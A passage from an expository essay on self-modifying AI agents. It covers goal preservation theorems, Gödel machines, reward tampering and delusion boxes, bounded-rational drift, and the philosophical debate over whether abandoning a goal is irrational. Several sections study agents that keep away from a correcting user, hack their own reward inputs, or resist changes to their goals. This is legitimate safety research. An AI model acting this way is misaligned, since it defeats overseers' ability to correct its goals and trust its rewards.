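The theorem guarantees the quality of a realistic agent's behaviour, but not that the agent will keep its utility function. The chess program could replace its utility function with the 0/1 function that gives it a point for every move its present policy would make. It would keep making the same moves, so Theorem 16 allows the change, even though its explicit utility function would no longer include winning. Someone fitting an as-if utility function to its moves could not detect the change. A simulated agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*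 (2019) likewise avoided creating successors whose reward functions would lead them to make worse choices by its own standard, but was indifferent to some changes that left their choices the same.

The guarantee also covers only the histories that the agent reaches. A chess program that always opens with its king's pawn may adopt a policy that plays absurdly after every other opening, since it will never use that part of the policy.

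### Hibbard's rule for ties and the Gödel machine

Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's agent also compares combinations of an action and a next policy, but it changes its policy only if a new one is strictly better than keeping the current one. Hibbard thought this reasonable, because an agent has no reason to go to the trouble of modifying itself for no gain, and proved that such an agent never modifies itself.

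Hibbard's result depends on his rule for ties and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess program values both of its options at 6, so under Hibbard's rule it would keep playing. Theorem 16 needs no such rule, and shows that a realistic agent is safe however it settles ties. If one move earns an extra 0.01 in reward now but also triggers the rewrite, the ignorant program values that move at 6.01, so there is no longer a tie and it rewrites itself. The realistic program values the move at 1.51 and avoids it.

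Schmidhuber (2003) had set a stricter condition in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that starts as an ordinary problem solver and a routine that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code and utility function, and its information about its environment. The machine replaces any part of its code, including the proof searcher, as soon as it proves that doing so now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone would let the machine keep searching, so a replacement that meets this condition is also better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber notes that the machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

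In one variant, the Gödel machine accepts any change that provably makes things no worse, so it settles ties in favour of change. Theorem 16 suggests that this rule is as safe for the original goal as Hibbard's preference for not self-modifying, but it may preserve little else about the machine. If the best policy in a dull environment is to press one button as fast as possible for ever, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

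Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so requiring a proof makes the machine pass over some real improvements. It may also run out of time before it finds a proof. The agents in the 2016 model need no proofs, but only because they calculate expected utilities perfectly. Both designs simulate possible futures and judge them by the current utility function, an approach that *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls an "elegant solution" to the danger that an agent will alter its own reward function.

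### What the realistic result takes for granted

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's belief and utility function are modification-independent, meaning that they depend on events in the world and not on what the agent has done to itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides this assumption into three conditions, and each can fail:

- The agent's utility function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is false of the paperclip maker that changed its utility function in full view of the thumbtack maker to win its cooperation.
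- The utility function carries no information about what will happen in the world. This can fail if an engineer's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.
- The agent cares about the state of the world and not about which utility function it has. This is false of Bostrom's agent, whose terminal goal is to become compassionate.

The proof also depends on the agent being able to combine any world action with any modification or with none. Gallow's button-pressing Sia cannot do this, so she gives up her goal even though she foresees the change and judges the future by her present goal.

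Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. A chess program that hasn't worked out what the command does might type it to see what happens, and the theorem would not apply. They leave open how an agent should learn about such consequences. Designers often make agents try random actions to learn more about their environment, but this usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

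In the 2016 model, only the agent can change itself. Orseau and Ring had dropped this restriction in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which proposes a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment runs them and can alter them. The restriction limits what the 2016 theorems imply. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the 2016 results for all three kinds of agent unchanged. But it also cites them, together with later work on reward tampering, for the claim that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify human enforcement that stands in its way. The theorems cannot support that claim on their own, because the model includes no humans.

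The 2019 paper on reward tampering does include a person. Its agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and 1. Its best course depends on how it values the future:

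- If it scores each step by the reward function then in place, it sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.
- If it is realistic, it keeps away from the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- If it scores the future by its present reward function and ignores the effect of changes on its later actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

When its goal is wrong, the realistic agent still preserves it perfectly. A user can correct the mistake in an ignorant agent, though the same ignorance would let a rover wreck its own computer. Common learning algorithms may already differ in whether they account for changes to their reward function. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, so some versions of it may take such changes into account. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action that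 looks best, and may ignore them.

### Tampering with what the utility function measures

A realistic agent that protects its utility function can still manipulate the inputs to that function. The chess program's utility is the reward it observes. If it can hack the chessboard software to report a reward of 1 at every step, its expected utility under its current utility function is 10 instead of 6. The hack doesn't require changing that function, so Theorem 16 gives no protection against it.

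Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of cheating with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations before they reach it. Suppose that an agent seeks reward, gives the existence of such a box a probability p, and averages a reward of r without it. Using the box is worth at least p a step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

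p > 1/(2 − r).

For the chess program, r is 0.6, so it needs to be about 71% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a goal defined by its observations will also use the box, and so will an agent that tries to predict its observations. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use it consistently, because it learns little from a box that shows it only what it has programmed. They add that a Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent the cheating, since using the box raises utility as the machine defines it.

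They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, an agent with a delusion box can give itself full reward for as long as its original code keeps running, so it can lose reward only by losing that code. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The hedonistic agent could reach the same state by rewriting its utility function, but this agent leaves its utility function unchanged.

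Hibbard's remedy is to define utility in terms of a model of the world that the agent learns, so that observations serve as evidence and not as rewards. In one example in *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the next value of a changing variable. If it watches the variable, it can predict three values out of four and has to guess the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its observations accurate while it needs them, but in a fully predictable world it would eventually need none. Hibbard also supports the argument with two examples rather than a general proof, and designers have to describe what they care about in terms that will match something in the agent's learned model. In *Utility function security in artificially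 intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy concluded in 2013 that this kind of cheating remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent maximises expected utility perfectly, and one might hope that an almost perfect agent would be almost as safe as a perfect one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, proved that this can be badly wrong. Their agent's first choice may fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to ε. If its policy at step t has a shortfall of δ, discounting shrinks this to γᵗ⁻¹δ from the standpoint of step 1. The agent tolerates that loss as long as it is no more than ε, so the later shortfall can be as large as

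δ = ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The limit grows exponentially with t.

Suppose the chess program tolerates an error of 0.01. It could then adopt the policy of blundering after the eccentric reply, which loses only 0.0045. It could also plan to play properly for 59 steps and then rewrite itself. The loss, calculated at the start, is 5 × 0.9⁵⁹, or just under 0.01. At step 60, however, the program's prospects are worth 1 by its original utility function instead of 6. A program that could not rewrite itself, and whose choices were always within 0.01 of the best, would still have prospects worth at least 5.99.

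These are worst cases, and Tětek and his colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline in this way. An agent that cares as little about the distant future as its discount factor implies has lost almost nothing. The result is more worrying for designers who discount future rewards only to make the calculations manageable, but want good chess at step 60 as much as at step 1.

Errors of knowledge don't build up in the same way. If a perfect maximiser has a utility function that is wrong by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time, which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The error doesn't grow because the agent never chooses a successor that is worse according to its current utility function. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. They also wonder whether an agent that knew it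 made errors in choosing would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge need not help, because the agent can make the same errors when it reasons about them.

Setting ε to zero gives a much simpler proof of Theorem 16, and Tětek and his colleagues use that proof to correct the theorem's original wording. They say the equality holds "almost surely" (with probability 1), not for every sequence of percepts. The correction matters only if the agent can meet percepts it considered impossible. Both papers assume finitely many percepts and a belief that gives each one a positive probability, so every finite sequence has a positive probability and the two versions are equivalent.

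In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that modify how they learn. In one example, a program sorts numbers into two classes with a polynomial curve and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility on the data it has. Each increase can improve the fit, but without a limit on the degree, the program can eventually fit any pattern of labels, including pure noise. A good fit is then only weak evidence of accuracy on new cases. They prove that the usual guarantees of learning from a finite sample survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the predictors the agent could reach, where capacity is roughly how many different patterns they can fit. They propose that an agent accept a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity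 under a limit that depends on the amount of data.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 16. Wang et al.'s agent accepts any change that provably raises its immediate utility, whereas a realistic agent considers the whole future and starts with a belief that already covers every percept. Their agent is closer to existing systems that improve their own code, which usually keep a change if it raises a test score, without proving anything about it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human feedback. An agent that has increased its capacity without limit may fit all the corrections it receives and still fail to generalise from them, even if it never tried to protect its goals.

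## Whether giving up a goal is irrational

The theorems on self-modification show that an agent will protect its goal if it judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how it would act after a change. They don't show that judging the future in some other way would be a mistake. Omohundro and Bostrom seem to need that further claim, because they expect almost any rational agent to preserve its goals. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They argue that an agent can deliberately give up a goal without being irrational in the sense that Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction requires.

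### No moment of failure

The argument uses a distinction between two kinds of rationality. An agent is means-rational if it adopts suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses its ends on the basis of reasons. A man who wants to catch a train but stays in bed is not means-rational. If he gets up and then wonders whether the journey is worth making, he is exercising ends-rationality.

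An ends-rational agent could clearly give up a goal, since it might find that it had no good reason to pursue it. But people who predict goal preservation usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. On that view, an intelligent agent need not have reasons for its ends. Southan and colleagues therefore ask whether it would be irrational for an agent that is only means-rational to give up a goal.

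Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The argument that she has done nothing irrational runs roughly as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Until Ronya abandons her goal she has not failed to achieve it, because nobody has offered her any cake.
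3. After she abandons it, eating cake is no longer her goal, so in declining she does not fail to take a means to any goal of hers.
4. At no moment, then, does she fail to take a means that rationality requires of her.

Southan and colleagues conclude only that means-rationality permits Ronya to give up her goal. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals, or claim that an agent would gain anything by doing so.

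An agent may also have other kinds of reasons to keep a goal. A woman who is happier because her values are consistent makes a mistake about her own well-being if she stops caring about consistency. This reason may not apply to a machine, because a machine may have no well-being. Someone who believes that killing is objectively wrong has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, whatever his other goals are. The general argument for goal preservation cannot rely on this reason, because it does not assume that there are objective moral facts.

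### Marian and the button

Most people's first reaction is that Ronya made a mistake on Monday night. Häggström had already made the standard argument for this view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A paperclip maximiser that is considering whether to adopt another goal still has the goal of making paperclips, so it should decide by that goal.

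Critics sharpened this objection by simplifying one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal. If she doesn't, then on the second day she will no longer want a blue wall and will leave the job unfinished. She knows this and does not press the button.

By the reasoning applied to Ronya, Marian is never irrational. She paints on the first day, when she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants one. The critics reply that she is irrational when she decides not to press, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing is necessary for that.

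Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. If Marian threw away her paint on the first day and still wanted a blue wall on the second, she would have a goal she could not achieve. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

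The critics answer that someone is means-irrational when she fails to take the means she believes necessary to her goal, whether or not she achieves it. A person can be rational and still fail, as Marian would if it rained for a week, or irrational and succeed by luck. Marian is means-irrational on the first day, because she fails to take those means while she still has the goal.

The exception is also hard to justify. Suppose a mother wants her children to inherit her house, knows that an unsigned will is void, and leaves hers unsigned. When the plan fails she will be dead and have no goals, so she too never fails at a goal she still has. Yet she seems to be a clear case of someone who neglects the means to her end. Southan and colleagues could limit their exception to cases where the missing means is the goal itself, but their reason for it would also cover the will.

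They also discuss a goal-first objection, which gives priority to the goal over the agent who has it. Judged by the goal of eating any cake on offer, Ronya's refusal on Tuesday is a failure, whatever she wants by then. Southan replies that Ronya never fails by her own goal, only by one she no longer has. Means-rationality concerns an agent's pursuit of its own goals, so it doesn't require anyone to pursue a goal that nobody has any longer.

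### Wide and narrow requirements

Philosophers had been arguing about whether a person can satisfy means-rationality by dropping an end long before anyone applied the question to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a combination of attitudes that nearly everyone considers incoherent. At some time t, a person intends an end E, believes that she will achieve E only if she intends at t to do M, and does not intend to do M. Philosophers disagree about what exactly rationality requires of her:

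- On the narrow-scope reading, if she intends E and has the belief about M, she is required to intend M.
- On the wide-scope reading, she is required to avoid the combination, which she can do by intending M, by giving up E, or by giving up the belief.

The wide-scope reading became popular because of cases like a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill his rival. If we ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow-scope reading implies that he ought to intend the murder. On the wide-scope reading, he can satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

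Ronya can make the same defence. She satisfies the wide-scope requirement by abandoning her goal, just as she would have by keeping it and eating the cake. On the narrow reading, she is required to intend to keep the goal as long as she has it and believes that keeping it is necessary, and abandoning it does not comply with that requirement. The requirement no longer applies once she has abandoned the goal, so the critics have to argue that she made her mistake when she chose.

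Marian is harder to defend. If she keeps her intention to paint the wall until the first day ends, and knows that this is her last chance to press, she has exactly the combination of attitudes that both readings prohibit. The wide reading permits her choice only if she gives up her intention as she decides not to press. It therefore supports deliberately abandoning a goal much better than it supports knowingly letting one lapse overnight.

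Whether an agent is incoherent also depends on when her last chance to act comes. A new doctoral student who intends to graduate need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention later. Similarly, if the button works until midnight, Marian can ignore it at noon without being incoherent.

The wide reading also has problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out. The reading counts the three ways of becoming coherent as equally good, yet giving up an inconvenient belief seems less rational than giving up the end or taking the means. Dropping the end can also look more like escaping the requirement than meeting it. This worry is especially serious for an agent that can rewrite itself, since it could satisfy every requirement of this kind by deleting all its goals. If the ruler cannot stop wanting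 power or change his belief, he has the opposite problem, because he can comply only by intending the murder.

Coherence is only part of what people mean by rationality, which also concerns what an agent has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which people have reason to do whatever, given their beliefs, would best satisfy their strongest present desires taken as a whole. If Marian most wants a blue wall, then on this theory she should press the button, even if she could become coherent by giving up that goal. On a rival theory, her reasons depend on whether a blue wall is worth having, but that is a question about ends and is outside the timing problem.

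Even on the first theory, the reason to press the button can be weak. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate must accept a commission before he can review a book, but he probably won't write the review if he accepts, so it is far from clear that he ought to accept. Likewise, if Marian tends to leave jobs half finished, pressing the button may only get her a half-blue wall. She may also want other things. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, and the same is true of preserving a goal.

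### Today's values or tomorrow's

Critics with a background in computer science prefer to state the disagreement as a choice between two sums. Let Vₜ(s) be the value that an agent places at time t on the state s, and let t₀ be the time at which it chooses. The agent might maximise either

Σ Vₜ₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ).

The realistic way of scoring the future uses the agent's present values throughout, while the hedonistic way uses whatever values the agent has when each state arrives. Suppose that Marian cares only about the state of the wall at the end of the second day, and that getting what she wants is worth 1.

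| Marian's choice | Scored by present values | Scored by later values |
|---|---|---|
| Presses, and paints the wall blue | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't press, and then wants nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't press, and then wants the wall left as it is | 0 | 1 |

She should press the button if she judges by her present values. If she judges by her later values, pressing is no better than coming to want the wall left as it is, and she should come to want that twice as strongly if she can. An agent that maximised the second sum would look for goals that were very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess program did. Some critics conclude that the timing problem concerns only agents of this kind.

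Others think it concerns agents that barely plan ahead, like a paperclip machine that plans only to the end of the current day. They must be extremely short-sighted, because a machine that plans even two steps ahead will usually protect its goal. But if that machine's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, it could drop the ban on killing in the first step, provided that killing would not yield more paperclips in the second.

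Southan rejects both diagnoses. The argument is not about what would satisfy an agent best, and Ronya need not gain any satisfaction from giving up cake. She also does not have to ignore the future. She can judge Tuesday by the goal she has on Monday, notice that she won't have that goal on Tuesday, and conclude that failing at it then will not matter.

This answer is hard to turn into a decision rule. Suppose an agent tries to minimise its expected number of failures at goals it still has. If Marian keeps her goal, there is a 10% chance that rain will stop her from finishing, so she expects 0.1 failures. If she lets the goal go, she expects none. Under this rule, she should let it go, along with any other goal that might fail. This requirement is much stronger than the permission Southan and colleagues defend.

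They can avoid this result by treating means-rationality as a set of requirements that an agent either breaks or doesn't. Being stopped by rain breaks no requirement, so Marian may keep her goal or drop it. But these requirements don't rank the options they permit, so we can't use them to predict which one she will choose. Expected utility theory does rank the options. If Marian's utility function assigns more utility to a future with a blue wall, whatever she wants by then, she chooses an option with lower expected utility when she declines to press.

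### What it takes to have a goal

People can lose some desires without harm. The coffee drinker wanted only to have whatever she liked at the time, so she lost nothing when her taste changed. Ronya's goal may be like hers, and Southan has conceded that cake is not the best example for the argument. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe wants this even if he someday stops caring about her, so he would fight hard to avoid becoming indifferent.

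Suppose Marian's utility function assigns 1 to any future in which the wall is blue or she no longer wants it to be, and 0 to all others. If she would be certain to finish the wall, she is indifferent to pressing the button, and she neither plans badly nor violates the axioms of expected utility theory. If her function instead assigns 1 only to futures with a blue wall, she gets nothing she wants if she doesn't press the button. The critics are right about this second case, but a rational agent need not have that utility function.

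Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an agent can fully have a goal without a desire to achieve it. One critic compares such an agent to an employee who tells the boss that finishing a report is a goal but has no desire to finish it. Southan defines a terminal goal more broadly, as any end that an agent pursues for its own sake, and sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent machine would care about its ends as people care about theirs. On this definition, a machine might pursue the destruction of buildings for its own sake without caring that it might lose interest in destroying them. Southan has also said that "timing problem" is not the best name for the argument, because the name came from an earlier version that relied more on timing. After the paper appeared, Southan was working on another about goals and desires.

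A critic can accept the broad definition and still expect advanced AI systems to protect their goals. People often care about outcomes as the father does, and nobody has a satisfactory formal account of a useful agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. Designers may therefore end up building machines that judge the future by their present values. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it differs from Omohundro's argument. It depends on how people are likely to build AI systems, so it gives little reason to expect the same of a machine unlike any built so far.

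Finding an explicit utility function in a machine's memory would not settle which kind of agent it is. An engineer might read "blue wall: 1" there and still not know whether the machine scores tomorrow's outcomes with that entry or with whatever entry is there tomorrow. To find out, the engineer would have to examine the part of the program that compares possible futures, or offer the machine the button.

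## What a self-modifying agent does with its own biases

A delivery robot takes the coast road to town, which takes 40 minutes, instead of the inland road, which takes 30. Suppose it loses a point for every minute of driving. Its utility function might also award 15 points for a view of the sea, so the coast road scores 15 − 40 = −25 and the inland road −30. Or the robot might care only about time, and its planner might miscalculate the inland drive as 45 minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that nobody can tell which explanation is right just by watching the robot drive.

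If the robot can rewrite itself and is realistic, it judges changes by its present utility function and foresees how it would drive afterwards. If it values the sea, it will refuse to become a robot that doesn't, because that robot would drive inland and score −30. If its planner is faulty and it finds the fault, it will fix it, because it will then score −30 instead of −40. The same reasoning that leads the robot to preserve a quirk in its utility function leads it to remove one in its planner. An observer who sees the repair learns something about which kind of quirk it was, but only by assuming that the robot repairs itself sensibly, because a decision to edit code is also behaviour and the theorem covers it.

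### Omohundro's case for clearing up one's goals

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that self-improving systems would write down their goals and try to act as economic theory says a rational agent should. Omohundro later described rational systems as an "attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves, since every irrationality is an opportunity for improvement.

The argument relies on money pumps. Omohundro imagines a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in Chicago, it will drive to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, burning fuel for no gain. Unlike the stamp collector, it loses resources without a dealer to cheat it. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is exploiting. A system that can inspect its own code can also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and Omohundro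 thinks it will try to remove all of them unless that would take too many resources.

The expected utility theorem does not establish this by itself, although Omohundro presents it as a consequence of the theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem does not mention exploitation. Showing that violating an axiom makes an agent worse off requires an additional money-pump argument. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction on the online reference site Arbital, begins its case with circular preferences.

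Even for circular preferences, Omohundro's argument doesn't show that a system has a reason to change its goals, because it could change its policy instead. The travelling system wastes fuel because it looks only one trip ahead. If it foresaw the whole circle, it could adopt a rule of making one trip and then staying put. It would end up in New York, which it prefers to Chicago, and still have all three preferences.

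An online discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, questions the other half of the prediction. The original poster asked why a program that "just happens" to make intelligent decisions, with no explicit goal inside it, would try to find out what its goals were or keep them stable. One commenter replied that an agent is by definition something that steers the future towards certain outcomes, and that its own design is an easily controlled part of that future. Another pointed out, and the first agreed, that such an agent need not write its goals down, just as one can construct a composite number without listing its factors. The resulting claim is narrower than Omohundro's because it covers only agents that compare possible futures, and a program that doesn't compare them has no reason to start.

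### No consistent heir to a circular preference

Suppose that the travelling system does decide to become consistent. It has to reverse at least one of its preferences, and there are three strict rankings that reverse only one:

| Successor's ranking, best first | Preference it reverses |
|---|---|
| Memphis, New York, Chicago | Chicago over Memphis |
| New York, Chicago, Memphis | Memphis over New York |
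| Chicago, Memphis, New York | New York over Chicago |

Left to themselves, these successors would settle in Memphis, New York and Chicago respectively. If the system cares only about where it ends up, it will rank the successors as it ranks the cities, preferring the Memphis-lover to the New York-lover, the New York-lover to the Chicago-lover, and the Chicago-lover to the Memphis-lover. Its preferences among successors are then circular too, and a programmer could lead it around the circle, charging it for each change of plan.

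The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because it assumes an agent with a utility function, and this system has none over the three cities. Becoming consistent changes the system's goals, whichever successor it picks. The Memphis-lover, for example, will pay to get from Chicago to Memphis, which the original preferences rank lower. But if travelling in circles burns $300 of fuel a year and the system cares enough about money, switching to any of the three successors is better than not switching. All three save the same $300, so the choice between them may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the system considers them. If it considers the Chicago-lover first, then the New York-lover and then the Memphis-lover, it will switch each time and end up loving Memphis.

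Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The circle can arise this way. If the system has three modules, one with each ranking in the table, and follows the majority, it will prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, each by two votes to one. Picking one of the three successors means letting one module overrule the other two. The modules could add up their utilities instead, but they would need a common scale, as Pettigrew's collective of selves did. A system is much better off if its circular choices come from a bug in comparing well-defined utilities, because those utilities determine what the repaired system should prefer.

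### Discounting and the later self

Preferences can also conflict across time. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) shows that someone who weights future goods by how far away they are will generally not follow the plan they chose as best, even if everything turns out as expected. The exception is someone who discounts at a constant rate, as in economists' standard model.

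Suppose an agent divides the value of a good by (1 + delay in days), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. It will have a choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11.

| Judged on | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Day 9 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15, but on day 10 it takes the reward of 10 instead. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. This agent appears to do the same, even though it applies the same rule every day.

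If the agent can rewrite itself on day 0, it has a reason to, because by its present values waiting is worth 0.34 more than taking the earlier reward. It would give up as much as 0.34 in value to make its later self wait. The simplest rewrite discounts by date instead of delay, so each unit that arrives on day t is worth 1/(1 + t), no matter when the agent judges it. On day 10 the new agent still compares 0.91 with 1.25, so it waits, and its plans never reverse again.

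The rewritten agent is still impatient on day 0, when it would take 10 units at once over 15 the next day because 15/2 is only 7.5. The rewrite makes its day 0 preferences permanent. If it had rewritten itself on day 10 instead, it would have kept that day's preferences and taken 10 units then over 15 on day 11. Its choices look stranger as time passes. On day 100, the rewritten agent will give up 100 units for 101 the next day, because 101/102 is slightly more than 100/101. Under the old rule, it would have demanded more than 200.

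The agent on day 0 has a reason to reject a constant daily discount factor, even though it would look tidier. A factor of one half matches how the agent now weights tomorrow, but it gives a unit on day 10 a weight of less than 0.001 instead of the agent's current 0.09.

All this assumes that the discounting belongs to the utility function. Suppose instead that the agent's explicit utility function values a unit equally on every day, and that a faulty planner applies the discount. Once the agent finds the fault, it will remove the discounting altogether and choose 15 units tomorrow over 10 today. An engineer could tell the two agents apart by offering them that choice immediately after the rewrite.

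Strotz made a similar distinction between people. He supposed that most of us are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train us out of it. The training changes some people's tastes. Others only learn to plan consistently, and their original bias toward the near future still shows now and then in splurges and binges.

### Choosers who cannot rewrite themselves

Suppose the agent cannot rewrite itself, and on day 0 someone offers it 1 unit immediately if it gives up the later choice. On day 0, the agent values 10 units on day 10 at 0.91 and 15 units on day 11 at 1.25. It will therefore accept the offer if it expects its later self to take the 10 units, and refuse if it expects its later self to wait for the 15.

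A naive chooser assumes that it will stick to its plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want on day 10 and plans accordingly. A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out, even when it later prefers something else.

| Chooser | Answer to the offer | What it gets | Worth on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses | 10 on day 10 | 0.91 |
| Sophisticated | Accepts | 1 on day 0 | 1 |
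| Resolute | Refuses | 15 on day 11 | 1.25 |

Naive choosers, whom Strotz called spendthrifts, have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem. Each of their choices seems to suit their concerns, but together the choices serve those concerns badly.

A sophisticated chooser can do better than 1 if it can bind itself. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. A contract is less secure than a rewrite, which removes the wish to escape. On day 10, a chooser bound by contract would give up as much as 2.5 units (10 minus 7.5) to get out of it.

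The resolute chooser does as well as the rewritten agent without having to rewrite itself, but on day 10 it takes an option it then values at 7.5 over one it values at 10. Strotz considered it irrational to follow a plan merely because it was once the best one. A defender of resolute choice can answer that a policy of keeping to plans is worth more on day 0 than either alternative in the table. The resolute chooser and the rewritten agent both wait on day 10 and differ only in what they want while waiting. The dispute therefore disappears for anyone who uses only as-if utility functions, since the same function fits both agents' behavior.

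### Which flaws grow

Tětek and colleagues found that an agent's errors in choosing actions can grow, while errors in its utility function, beliefs or discount factor do not. This is because an agent with a faulty planner has to use that planner to choose its own repairs.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the most an agent can have ahead of it at any step is 10. For errors of 0.01, these are the limits on how much of that it could be losing:

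| Flaw | At step 1 | At step 31 | At step 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in choosing | 0.01 | 0.24 | 5.6 |
| Error in the utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error in beliefs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The chess program that planned to rewrite itself after 59 good steps would have lost most of its prospects. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies in which each adopts the next, and the outcome is even worse. With these numbers, an agent following the chain acts perfectly for 66 steps and then scores 0 forever.

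Heavier discounting speeds up the decline because it gives distant disasters less weight. With a factor of 0.99, the limit of 0.01 would less than double in 60 steps. The limits in the first row are also averages over what the agent might observe. If its first observation has one chance in a thousand of being a certain rare signal, the agent could adopt a policy that scores 0 forever after that signal, at an expected loss of 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. The agent would then be ruined at step 2 if the signal came.

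The other two rows start higher. Errors in beliefs cause larger losses than errors in utilities because small errors in each forecast add up the further ahead the agent looks. But the agent makes a new forecast at every step, so the limit doesn't change. Random errors don't cancel out either. Suppose that two actions are really worth 1 and 0.98 at each step, and that the agent's utility function is off by 0.01 in a random direction for each. A quarter of the time, both will appear to be worth 0.99. If the agent then picks the worse one, it loses 0.02 × ¼ = 0.005 a step on average, for a total of 0.05.

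A wrong discount factor can do far more damage, even though the damage doesn't grow over time. Suppose the right factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It would rather score 1 for seven steps and 0 ever after than score 0 for seven steps and 1 ever after, because it values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With the right factor, they are worth about 7 and 93. The agent will make this kind of mistake as readily at step 61 as at step 1, and it has no reason to correct its discount factor, because it would judge the correction using its current factor.

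Omohundro's account of systems drawn towards rationality assumes that each repair leaves the agent at least as good at choosing the next one. But small errors in choosing repairs can lead the agent steadily away from rationality, at least if nobody outside it can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour, as Tětek and colleagues assume.

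## Keeping a goal through new concepts and new versions of oneself

An agent with a flawless planner may want to keep its goal but be unable to. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the utility function covers every history the agent could encounter and that the agent can work out how each possible successor would behave. In practice, an agent may discover things in the world that its utility function doesn't cover, or want to replace itself with a system too capable for it to predict.

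### A goal defined over the wrong world

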